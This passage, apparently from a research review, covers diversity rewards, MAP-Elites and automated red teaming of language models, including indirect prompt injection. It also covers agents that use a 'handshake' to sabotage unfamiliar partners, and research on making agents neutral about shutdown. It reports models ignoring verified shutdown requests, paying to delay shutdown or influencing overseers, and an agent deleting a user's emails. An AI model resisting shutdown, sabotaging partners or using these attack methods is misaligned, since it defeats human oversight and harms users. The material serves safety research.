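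The effects on accuracy are mixed but have been best in maths, where the reward for a correct answer is clear and variety helps the model find solutions during training. Compared with GRPO, Darling raised pass@1 by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. It raised pass@128 by 7.6 and 10.2 points respectively. SetPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on six benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%, and Li and colleagues report that it added less than 10% to the training time.

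Darling also improved the quality of open-ended answers, but only part of that gain came from its diversity reward. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the 8-billion-parameter model won 48.7% of comparisons after GRPO and 55.2% after Darling. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 52.6%, so that change alone accounts for more than half of the gain. The same change raised variety only from 2.08 to 2.28 distinct answers, so the diversity reward accounts for the rest of Darling's increase in variety.

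GAPO left general abilities roughly unchanged. Anschel and colleagues tested the larger model on about 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Accuracy on school maths fell from 83.5% to 77.2% when they required an exact answer format, but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% when they accepted other formats, so the model probably became less consistent in its formatting rather than worse at maths. The other scores moved by 1.5 to 2.4 points in both directions, which could easily be chance with so few questions.

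When Wang and colleagues added their diversity score to GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on all six of their main tests. The same change lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on ethical questions from 69.5% to 66.8% and on common-sense questions from 69.4% to 66.9%, but raised it on most of the other tests.

For open-ended writing, greater variety can somewhat reduce the quality of each answer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with groups of eight, the first answer to each prompt scored 9.07 on average after GRPO and 8.70 after Team-GRPO, both well above the untrained model's 7.58. The GRPO model would therefore be slightly better for a user who asks once, and the Team-GRPO model would be better for one who wants several ideas. In the experiments with groups of two, when asked ten times for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model gave the number 23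 in seven of its answers, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

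## What does quality-diversity search produce?

Quality-diversity search produces a collection of separate solutions, whereas batch diversity rewards are meant to make a single model's outputs varied. Quality-diversity search developed partly from novelty search, an evolutionary method that does not select for quality.

### Novelty search

Suppose a robot must find its way through a maze, and its score depends on how close to the exit it stops. A dead end beside the exit then scores well, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring robots gets stuck there. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the goal and scored each robot by how much its behaviour differed from that of other robots:

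novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ).

The sum runs over the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. A robot enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was the place where it stopped.

For example, suppose k is 2 and the two nearest stopping places are 1 and 3 units away. The robot's novelty is 2. If another robot later stops half a unit away, the same behaviour scores only 0.75, so novelty is a history-dependent reward.

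In a maze with misleading dead ends, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked in 3 of 40 runs, and choosing robots at random worked in 4. But when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could score well by reaching new spots on the open ground outside without learning anything about the maze.

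The results also depended on the definition of "different". When the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the original maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in opposite corners could count as identical if they were equally far from the exit, so the search missed some that were on a useful route.

### Three steps of MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites adds a measure of quality and replaces distances with a grid. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* suggests using it to search for chess programs, with the share of games won as the measure of quality. Suppose the grid classifies each program as cautious or aggressive, and as slow or quick to move. The search starts with one program.

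| Step | Program copied | What the altered copy is like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Cautious, slow, wins 40% | Fills an empty cell |
| 1 | Cautious, slow (40%) | Aggressive, slow, wins 25% | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Aggressive, slow (25%) | Cautious, slow, wins 50% | Replaces the 40% program |
| 3 | Cautious, slow (50%) | Aggressive, slow, wins 20% | Loses to the 25% program |

After three steps, the archive holds a cautious program that wins 50% of its games and an aggressive one that wins 25%. Both cells for fast programs are still empty. Later copies may fill them, unless no program can have those features.

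Step 1 keeps a program that is worse than its parent, because programs compete only within their own cell. This helps in step 2, when the weak aggressive program produces the best cautious one. In Mouret and Clune's preliminary experiments with small neural networks, the ancestors of good solutions also often came from distant parts of the grid. MAP-Elites even found a better single solution than an evolutionary search that selected only for performance.

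### Variety between policies and within them

The archive's variety comes from differences between its policies, and each policy may behave the same way every time. A program stored for its aggressive play, for example, may open every game with the same move.

A program that was aggressive in only half of its games would fit the grid badly, because one test might put it in the aggressive cell and another in the cautious cell. A designer who wanted each program to vary its play could make variability a feature, for example by having each program play 20 games and measuring the spread of its opening moves. The search would then look for the best program at each level of variability.

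The designer could also draw a stored program at random before each game, as in the mixtures described earlier. But unless the designer gave the better programs more weight, the draw would pick the program that wins 25% of its games as often as the one that wins 50%.

### One network with many skills

Skill-discovery methods put the different behaviours into a single network. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), the training process draws a label at the start of each episode and gives it to the policy as an extra input. A second network tries to guess the label from the states that the policy visits. The policy earns

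log q − log p,

where q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct label and p is the probability of drawing that label. With four equally likely labels, a guess no better than chance earns the policy 0, and a certain and correct guess earns log 4, or about 1.39. The policy therefore learns to visit recognisably different states for each label.

The label is a cue in the sense used earlier. A separate term in DIAYN's objective encourages some randomness in individual actions, but a skill loses reward if it enters states that identify another skill. A deployed system's behaviour varies if it draws a new label for each episode, but the system keeps using one skill if the label stays the same.

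A developer can also distil an archive into one model, by recording episodes from every stored policy and training a new model to imitate them. If each recording comes with a label for its cell, the new model learns to follow the label, as in DIAYN. Without labels, the result depends on the kind of model. Suppose half of the recordings steer left around an obstacle and half steer right:

- A model that outputs one steering angle, trained to minimise squared error, learns the average and drives straight into the obstacle.
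- A model that outputs probabilities, but sees only its current position, chooses left or right at random and may change direction at the next step.
- A model that also sees its own earlier moves can choose at random once and then stick to that choice. Language models are in this position, because they see the text they have written so far.

Distillation could therefore turn variety between policies into randomness within one policy. This is an inference from how imitation works, not a measured result for MAP-Elites archives. The closest evidence in language models comes from Punjwani and Goldblum's student model, which learned from several explorers' solutions and used nearly as wide a range of strategies as the explorers did.

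Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that high-performing solutions have much in common, so they probably occupy a small part of the space of possible parameters even when their behaviour differs widely. This suggests that a compact model could represent a whole archive.

### Finding varied failures in language models

The main safety use of these methods is red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. An archive suits this job well because a developer needs many different attacks, and it does not matter that each stored attack is a fixed piece of text.

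Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to prompts that draw unsafe answers from a language model. Their grid had ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, and therefore 100 cells. Each step worked as follows:

1. Pick a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell.
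3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original's.
4. Give the new prompt to the target model.
5. Have another language model compare the answer with the answer to the prompt already in that cell, and keep whichever prompt drew the less safe answer.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers also used the method to find trivia questions that a model answered wrongly. The method filled 97% of the cells in that grid, compared with 90% for a version that wrote each question from scratch.

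A full grid can overstate how varied the attacks are. The search chooses the cell before it writes the prompt, and no classifier checks that the prompt belongs there. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter in step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of shared wording across the archive rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing the same effective prompts in many cells.

The success rate also depends on the judge. In a test on 100 specific harmful behaviours, one automatic classifier counted 66 successful prompts covering 41 behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8 prompts covering 7 behaviours. In a cybersecurity test, the automatic judge classified every prompt as successful, and human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them.

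Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts in 12 archives. On prompts from three other archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39%. The 0.3% figure comes from prompts that the original search had found against the old model, so it overstates how well the new model would resist an attacker who adapts. The model's scores on school maths and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

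Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach at OpenAI and trained a single attacker model. A language model first produced a wide range of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at a goal in one conversation. After the first attempt, its reward included the factor

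1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

The researchers multiplied the reward for novelty by the reward for success, so a new attempt earned little if it failed. In one version, they removed the part of the similarity score that reflected the attack's goal, so the score compared only style. The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo, where a higher diversity score means more varied attacks.

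| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Bonus for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, reward for differing from its own attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

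The trained attacker varied its attacks in response to the goal it received and the record of its earlier attempts. The variation did not come from random sampling, because the researchers tested the attacker at a temperature of zero. A policy with memory can learn this kind of turn-taking, which is useful here because the attacker will always have that record.

However, the attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals. The success rates in the table count any answer that a general moderation filter flagged. The attackers rewarded for differing from their own attempts succeeded only 3% of the time on tests specific to each goal. The method did better on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The reward for success there depended only on the specific goal, and the version that compared style succeeded 35% of the time, up from 2% without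 reinforcement learning.

The bonus for differing from earlier batches is a history-dependent reward. Its success rate varied greatly between training runs, and Beutel and colleagues found that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. *DiveR-CT* (2024) similarly reports that bonuses for attacks that differ in meaning from past ones encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

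All these targets are models from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence of how safe current models are. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies the approach beyond language models, searching for varied situations that expose strategic weaknesses in trained agents in multi-agent settings.

### Partners that learn to sabotage

Researchers also build sets of varied policies to train and test agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and Togelius, 2020) used MAP-Elites to create partners for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. An agent that adapted to its partner's style could do better than one with a single general strategy, but only if it identified the style correctly. Identifying the style was hard because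 the partner's behaviour also depended on how the agent played.

MAP-Elites needs a designer to choose the features. Adversarial diversity avoids this by rewarding policies for doing well with their usual partner and badly with the partners of other policies. A low score with an unfamiliar partner is supposed to show that the two use incompatible strategies, but a policy can also get a low score by sabotaging the game. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* that existing methods failed to produce teams that were varied, skilled and free of sabotage.

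A policy that sabotages only unfamiliar partners has to distinguish them from its usual partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes how policies can use early moves as a "handshake". If the partner does not respond as the usual partner would, the policy starts playing to lose. Tests with the usual partner would not reveal this behaviour.

The paper's remedy, mixed-play, starts an episode with a random mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar pairings. The usual partners then take over and earn reward for playing well. A failed handshake no longer proves that the partner is unfamiliar, so sabotage would sometimes reduce the reward the policy earns with its usual partner.

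In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that this remedy was not enough. They tested CoMeDi, which uses mixed-play, in a small kitchen from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

| Method | Score with usual partner | Score with the other policy's partner |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
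| Adversarial diversity with Lauffer and colleagues' remedy | 240 | 240 |

Agents trained with the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with a stranger, so that their partner could not finish any dishes. To confirm that CoMeDi's agents would sabotage on purpose, the researchers added a square to another game. Both players lost 0.1 points for every step that either of them stood on it. CoMeDi's agents learned to stand on the square when paired with a stranger.

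Under Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, a policy may be a bad match for some partners but must be the best possible response to at least one. Suppose two players each score 1 if they choose the same side of a road and 0 otherwise, and the second player can also block the road, which gives both −1. A second player rewarded for lowering the first player's score will always block the road. The new rule prevents this because blocking is never the best response. The most the second player can then do to lower the first player's score is choose the opposite side, and the first player's best defence is to choose each side half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5.

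Checking this rule against every possible partner would be impractical, so each policy trains only to do well with a partner called a manipulator. The manipulator's objective is to steer the policy towards strategies that work badly with the other policies. The researchers discard the manipulators after training. The method requires a lot of computation because each manipulator has to calculate how its behaviour will change what the policy learns.

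The score of 240 with both partners means that the remedy stopped the sabotage, but also that the two policies were compatible. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very few genuinely different strategies. Their method did find different strategies in a game where players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour. One pair learned to collect red coins and the other green. When the pairs were mixed, the agents adapted and still earned part of the reward.

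The resulting agents were not robust to every sensible partner. In a version of the coin game where agents could not see their partner's position, they scored 0.98 with their usual partner but only 0.25 with an adversary trained to find their weaknesses under the same rule.

### The safety of open-ended search

Novelty search is one approach to open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new and often more complex things without a fixed goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that this may be harder to control than ordinary training. In ordinary training, the designer tries to reward the desired result directly. In open-ended search, the designer rewards conditions that they guess might lead to that result, and the agents that emerge may pursue a goal different from both. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction,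 yet it produced humans who use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues allow that control may be possible. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and needed only 30 generations to produce tame foxes, but people who released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem caused ecological havoc without solving it. The researchers also don't think that agents should always pursue exactly what the search rewarded, since much of what people value comes from caring about more than reproduction. They leave open whether artificial agents would develop good values.

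*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is more hopeful about existing safety methods. It treats open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration, so techniques for exploring safely and limiting side effects might also apply to it. It also warns that the danger grows when a system acts directly on its environment.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, doubt that existing methods will be enough. By their definition, an open-ended system always keeps producing things that are harder to predict from what an observer knows now. A safety test today therefore cannot cover everything the system will do later. This is a good reason to keep testing, but unpredictable outputs, such as surprising poems, need not be harmful.

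Sheth and colleagues also argue that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once, but their evidence for this is weaker. They point to OpenClaw, an AI agent whose library of add-ons grew to more than 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. They also describe an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. These cases show that software can grow faster than people secure it and that long-running agents can fail, but neither failure came from a reward for novelty.

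Ordinary MAP-Elites is easier to control than a search without limits, because its grid has a fixed number of cells and people can test each stored solution before using it. The search can still be dangerous if it has to test candidates in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark in which MAP-Elites must find good solutions for a list of wanted cells without ever finding a high-scoring solution for a list of unwanted ones. In a simpler version, novelty search must discover as many behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search close to behaviours known to be safe, which would also limit how novel its discoveries could be.

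## Can a frequency penalty make an agent neutral about shutdown?

An agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal by running for longer. A capable agent might therefore try to stop people from shutting it down, for example by hiding its behaviour, manipulating its overseers or copying itself to another server. The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that pursues goals well but never resists shutdown.

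Today's models sometimes carry on when an authorised person tells them to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on software tasks and gave each model a way to check the request's digital signature. Averaged over seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. In some cases a model confirmed that the request was genuine but continued anyway, citing unfinished work.

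### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Developers could train agents to do what people want, or to be averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that both approaches depend on complicated human judgements. For example, an agent counts as resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying its user. Thornley proposes a simpler condition as a backup in case both approaches fail.

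A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters before shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose a badly trained agent cares only about making paperclips. Under POST, it prefers making ten paperclips in an hour to making five in an hour. But it has no preference between making five in one hour and a thousand in two hours, so it would choose between those at random.

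An exact tie in value would be too fragile to keep an agent neutral about shutdown. If the one-hour and two-hour runs were equally good, one more paperclip in the second hour would make the agent prefer the longer run. Theorems by Soares and colleagues in 2015 and by Thornley in 2024 show that agents whose only ties are of this kind, which economists call agents with complete preferences, will rarely be neutral about when shutdown happens.

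POST requires incomplete preferences. Thornley's example is a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint choc chip, but always chooses mint choc chip over plain mint. Adding chocolate improves the mint but doesn't make the person prefer it to pistachio. POST is more extreme, because no improvement, however large, can create a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

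### How the reward works

DReST trains for POST through its penalty on repeating a length within a series of identical-looking mini-episodes. In the experiments the task is to collect coins, and a coin earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · (c/m),

where:

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the experiments;
- i is the position of the current mini-episode in the series;
- N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length as it does now;
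- k is the number of lengths it can choose from;
- c is the value of the coin;
- m is the most that the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it chose.

If the agent had divided its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i−1)/k times. The factor λ^(N − (i−1)/k) is therefore 1 for a length that the agent has chosen exactly that often, less than 1 for a length it has chosen more often, and more than 1 for a length it has chosen less often. Without the (i−1)/k term, rewards would shrink throughout the series even for an agent that divided its choices evenly. By the last of 64 mini-episodes, they would be about 4% of their starting level.

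Now take a series of two mini-episodes with two possible lengths, and suppose that the agent always collects the best coins for its chosen length. The factor in the first mini-episode is 0.9⁰ = 1. In the second it is 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.949 if the agent repeats its choice and 0.9^−0.5 ≈ 1.054 if it switches. Since the agent cannot remember its first choice, it can only set the probability of choosing each length, and an even split gives it the best chance of switching:

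| Probability of choosing the long trajectory | Chance of repeating | Average factor in the second mini-episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.949 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.988 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.001 |

Thornley and colleagues score agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, measured in bits, so an even split between two lengths scores 1. Usefulness is the average share the agent collects of the coins available at its chosen length. Under their optimality theorem, every policy that maximises expected total reward in any series of two or more mini-episodes has the highest possible score on both measures.

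For some long series, however, a direct calculation contradicts the claim about neutrality. With λ = 0.9, two lengths and 64 mini-episodes, an agent that chooses evenly earns an average total of 66.9, while one that chooses the long trajectory 30% of the time earns 67.6. The rewards for its rare long trajectories are multiplied by unusually large factors, which grow as the series continues. The advantage is only about 1%, and in a series of 32 mini-episodes the even split is best. An algorithm that credits each choice with only its own reward also favours the even split, whatever the length of the series, because the rarer choice then always earns more on average.

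### Collecting coins in a grid

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that move around a small grid. In the main grid, a mini-episode lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agent does best by collecting a coin worth 2 in a short mini-episode and a coin worth 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins, each for 131,072 mini-episodes.

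| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents pressed the button nearly every time, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time and then usually collected the right coin for the length they had chosen. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, because each mini-episode trained both the choice of length and the collecting.

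To divide by m, the designer must know the best possible result for each length, which is easy in a grid but hard in most real tasks. The researchers therefore tried leaving out the division in a grid where one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time, so the agents still randomised but could strongly favour one length.

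DReST can offset such large differences in value because the penalty compounds. With λ = 0.9, if the agent has chosen one length 22 more times than the other, the factor for that length is about a tenth of the other's. A smaller λ would offset still larger differences.

### Unfamiliar grids

Each agent in the first study learned a table of probabilities for a single grid, so the results did not show whether neutrality carries over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. They used PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, which both rely on a critic that estimates future reward. Because the reward depends on choices that the agent cannot observe, the critic's estimates could have failed to settle, but training succeeded.

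| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality on new grids | Usefulness on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The researchers had not expected DReST to make the agents more useful, and on the training grids the ordinary agents were more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The way usefulness is measured could also explain the result. An agent is compared only with the best result for the trajectory length it chose, so if short trajectories are easier to get right in an unfamiliar grid, an agent that chooses them more often will score higher even if it is no better at collecting coins. The overall scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

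### Language models that can pay to delay shutdown

Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written scenarios. In one scenario, the model writes a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time and write a memo that scores 7 or 6, or ask for more time and write one that scores 10 or 8. A model that satisfies POST would choose at random between the 7 and the 10 and never choose the 6 or the 8. The training grouped 32 mini-episodes of each scenario into a series.

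After training, both models did almost exactly this on 500 scenarios about unfamiliar kinds of task. Qwen's neutrality rose from 0.009 to 0.998 and Llama's from 0.709 to 0.999, and both scored 1.000 for usefulness. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model, so the scores measure its disposition in a single episode. The models were also not relying on cues in the prompts, because relying on them would have made neutrality in each scenario low.

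A second test asked whether the models would pay to change when shutdown happens, which they had not done in training. In one scenario, the model is drafting a speech:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% chance, speech scores 4 | 40% chance, speech scores 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 30% chance, speech scores 3 | 70% chance, speech scores 8 | 6.5 |

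Influencing shutdown lowers the score by a point whichever shutdown time occurs, but it raises the expected score overall because it makes a late shutdown more likely. A model that maximised its expected score would therefore influence shutdown, but a neutral one would not.

| Model | Average probability of paying | Share of scenarios in which paying is the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
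| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

If a developer always used the trained Qwen's likeliest answer, the model would almost never pay. With ordinary sampling, it would pay in about three cases out of ten, whereas full neutrality requires that probability to be zero.

Three control tests, with 200 scenarios each, checked whether the models had learned a simpler rule, such as avoiding any option that mentions changing the shutdown time. The trained Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score at every length. It was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown made no difference to those scores, and weakly avoided it when it lowered both those scores and the expected score. A neutral agent would behave this way. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this improved the score at every length,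 so it probably learned something closer to the simpler rule. Its fall from 0.42 to 0.23 is therefore weaker evidence of neutrality than Qwen's result.

An earlier experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, used prompts in which the model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. DReST reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

### From choosing at random to accepting shutdown

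Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long trajectories need not resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world cannot choose its trajectory's length outright. Resistance might fail, and people might change their minds about shutting the agent down. A competent agent will therefore treat every length as possible no matter what it does, and its actions can only change how likely each length is.

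The argument then needs the principle that an agent will not give anything up to change the probabilities of outcomes it has no preference between. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose the flavour of your free cone, and you have no preference between the flavours. You would not pay a dollar to make mint more likely. By the same reasoning, an agent with no preference between different lengths will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls this conclusion Neutrality.

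For example, suppose that an agent which cares only about paperclips can either allow shutdown or spend some resources on resisting it:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it always allows shutdown. The argument applies to any goal, as long as resistance uses up resources the agent could have put towards that goal.

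The full proof uses several conditions, and the experiments test only some of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| POST | Random choice between lengths and firm preferences within each length | Tested directly, in new grids and new written scenarios |
| Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness | Consistency rules that extend POST from certain outcomes to gambles | Not tested separately |
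| If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts | The ice cream principle | Not tested separately |
| Neutrality | No paying to change the probabilities of different lengths | Tested in written scenarios, with partial success |
| Maximality | With more than two options, never choosing one that is worse than another available option | Not tested |
| Resisting Shutdown is Costly | An alternative that is better for at least one length and no worse for any other | Built into the scenarios, so not tested |

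The speech scenarios are evidence for the reasoning from POST to Neutrality, because the models changed their behaviour towards gambles without any training on them. But the models were choosing between labelled options in a short text, so the experiments did not test whether an agent with real tools would interfere with its off switch.

Much of the argument depends on the ice cream principle, and one reason to expect agents to follow it is weaker than it looks. Thornley imagines an agent that fetches coffee. Training need not stop it from choosing at random between two identical cups, but will stop it from spending the user's money to get one of them more often. The user does not care which cup arrives, but often cares whether the agent runs long enough to finish its work. If later training rewards an agent for results in situations where it can give something up to keep running, the agent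 will learn to do so.

Thornley and colleagues give another reason that does not depend on what the user wants. An agent that uses resources to make long trajectories more likely is wasting them, because it could have made the same change without using any, by choosing long trajectories more often when it had a free choice. This applies even to an agent whose choices are only roughly even. But the argument holds only if training removes this kind of waste by stopping the agent from using resources this way. Training could instead remove it by making the agent choose long trajectories more often, which would destroy POST.

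An agent with incomplete preferences might also try to complete them, because a series of trades can sometimes lead such an agent to pay for something it could have had free at the start. Thornley argues that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, so it has no need to change its preferences. Some philosophers consider such planning irrational, but for this purpose developers only need to be able to train it.

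### Cases that neutrality does not cover

A neutral agent can still block shutdown by accident. Thornley's example is a paperclip factory that happens to stand on top of the only off switch. If there are several independent ways to shut the agent down, it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested harder cases, in which the agent learns something useful by surviving an attempt to resist. Suppose that in the paperclip example, an agent that resists and survives concludes that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting is now worse if shutdown comes early but better if it comes late, so Neutrality does not determine which option the agent chooses. Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, does. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up the value of an option at each length and ignores how its choice affects the probability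 of each length. If both lengths have equal weight, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists.

Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly. The agent would prefer a minimal effort because it uses fewer resources and because surviving after it would be even better evidence of power. In Thornley's version of the example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of avoiding early shutdown from 10% to only 10.01%. The prediction depends on the agent treating its survival as evidence of its power, and no experiment has tested whether agents do.

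Another gap is called managing the news. Thornley adapts an example from Soares and colleagues in which an agent that will earn $2 is waiting for a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, the agent will earn nothing more and shutdown will come late. If the toss goes well, the agent could earn another $3, but it has only a 20% chance of running long enough to do so.

Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well, raising the chance of late shutdown in that case to 80%. The robot does not change earnings if shutdown comes early. If shutdown comes late, however, the toss is now more likely to have gone well, so average earnings rise from $2.50 to $3.33. A neutral agent would therefore build the robot, even though it would not resist shutdown itself after seeing the result of the toss.

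Thornley replies that building the robot would use resources. If it cost $1, the agent would no longer build it. But if both lengths have equal weight, the agent would still build a robot that cost less than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that the agent would choose the cheapest way to build it and would spend nothing on hiding it, so people would probably notice.

The robot is one example of a general concern that a neutral agent might create agents that are not neutral. Copies of the original would also be neutral, and Thornley argues that making a copy resist shutdown without losing its abilities would require its own difficult training process. But a capable agent could much more easily use an existing model that nobody had trained to be neutral.

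Neutrality also covers only shutdown, not other kinds of interference. Thornley counts this as an advantage. Being hit by a car is not shutdown, so a neutralronot will still wait for a gap in the traffic. For the same reason, a neutral agent may spend resources to avoid people who would obstruct its plans without shutting it down, and it has a reason to hide a plan if doing so prevents that obstruction. Overseers can reduce this incentive by responding to bad behaviour with shutdown instead of lesser measures.

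### What neutrality costs

The main published criticism concerns how much useful work neutral agents give up. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that longer trajectories are often better because the agent can do more good in them, and that the usefulness score does not count this loss. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the agent can collect a coin worth at most 2 on a short trajectory and at most 4 on a long one. An agent that always takes the best long trajectory collects 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. Both have a usefulness of 1, because each collects everything available at the length it chose.

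Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the long trajectory becomes more valuable. With two trajectory lengths, however, the neutral agent always loses less than half of what it could have earned. If the second coin were worth 100, for example, the agent would average 51, a loss of 49%. With ten lengths, of which only the longest is worth much, it could lose nearly 90%.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They avoid that measure because an agent would have to prefer longer trajectories to score highly on it, and they want to prevent that preference. They plan to test how much neutral agents achieve overall, without adjusting for trajectory length.

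Thornley also argues that neutral agents will not choose lengths at random in deployment. Under Neutrality+, an agent acts as though it cannot change the probability of shutdown at each moment. If it can earn its user either $1 now or nothing now and $3 in the next step, it still chooses the $3, and developers can set how much weight it gives to later steps. The loss that Thorstad describes in the grids therefore need not carry over directly to an agent that is uncertain how long it will run.

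A different loss remains, because the agent ignores useful ways of avoiding shutdown as well as harmful ones. Thornley gives an example in which an agent tries to increase its user's bank balance:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1% chance, $1 | 99% chance, $101 | $100 |
| Steal | 99% chance, $2 | 1% chance, $102 | $3 |

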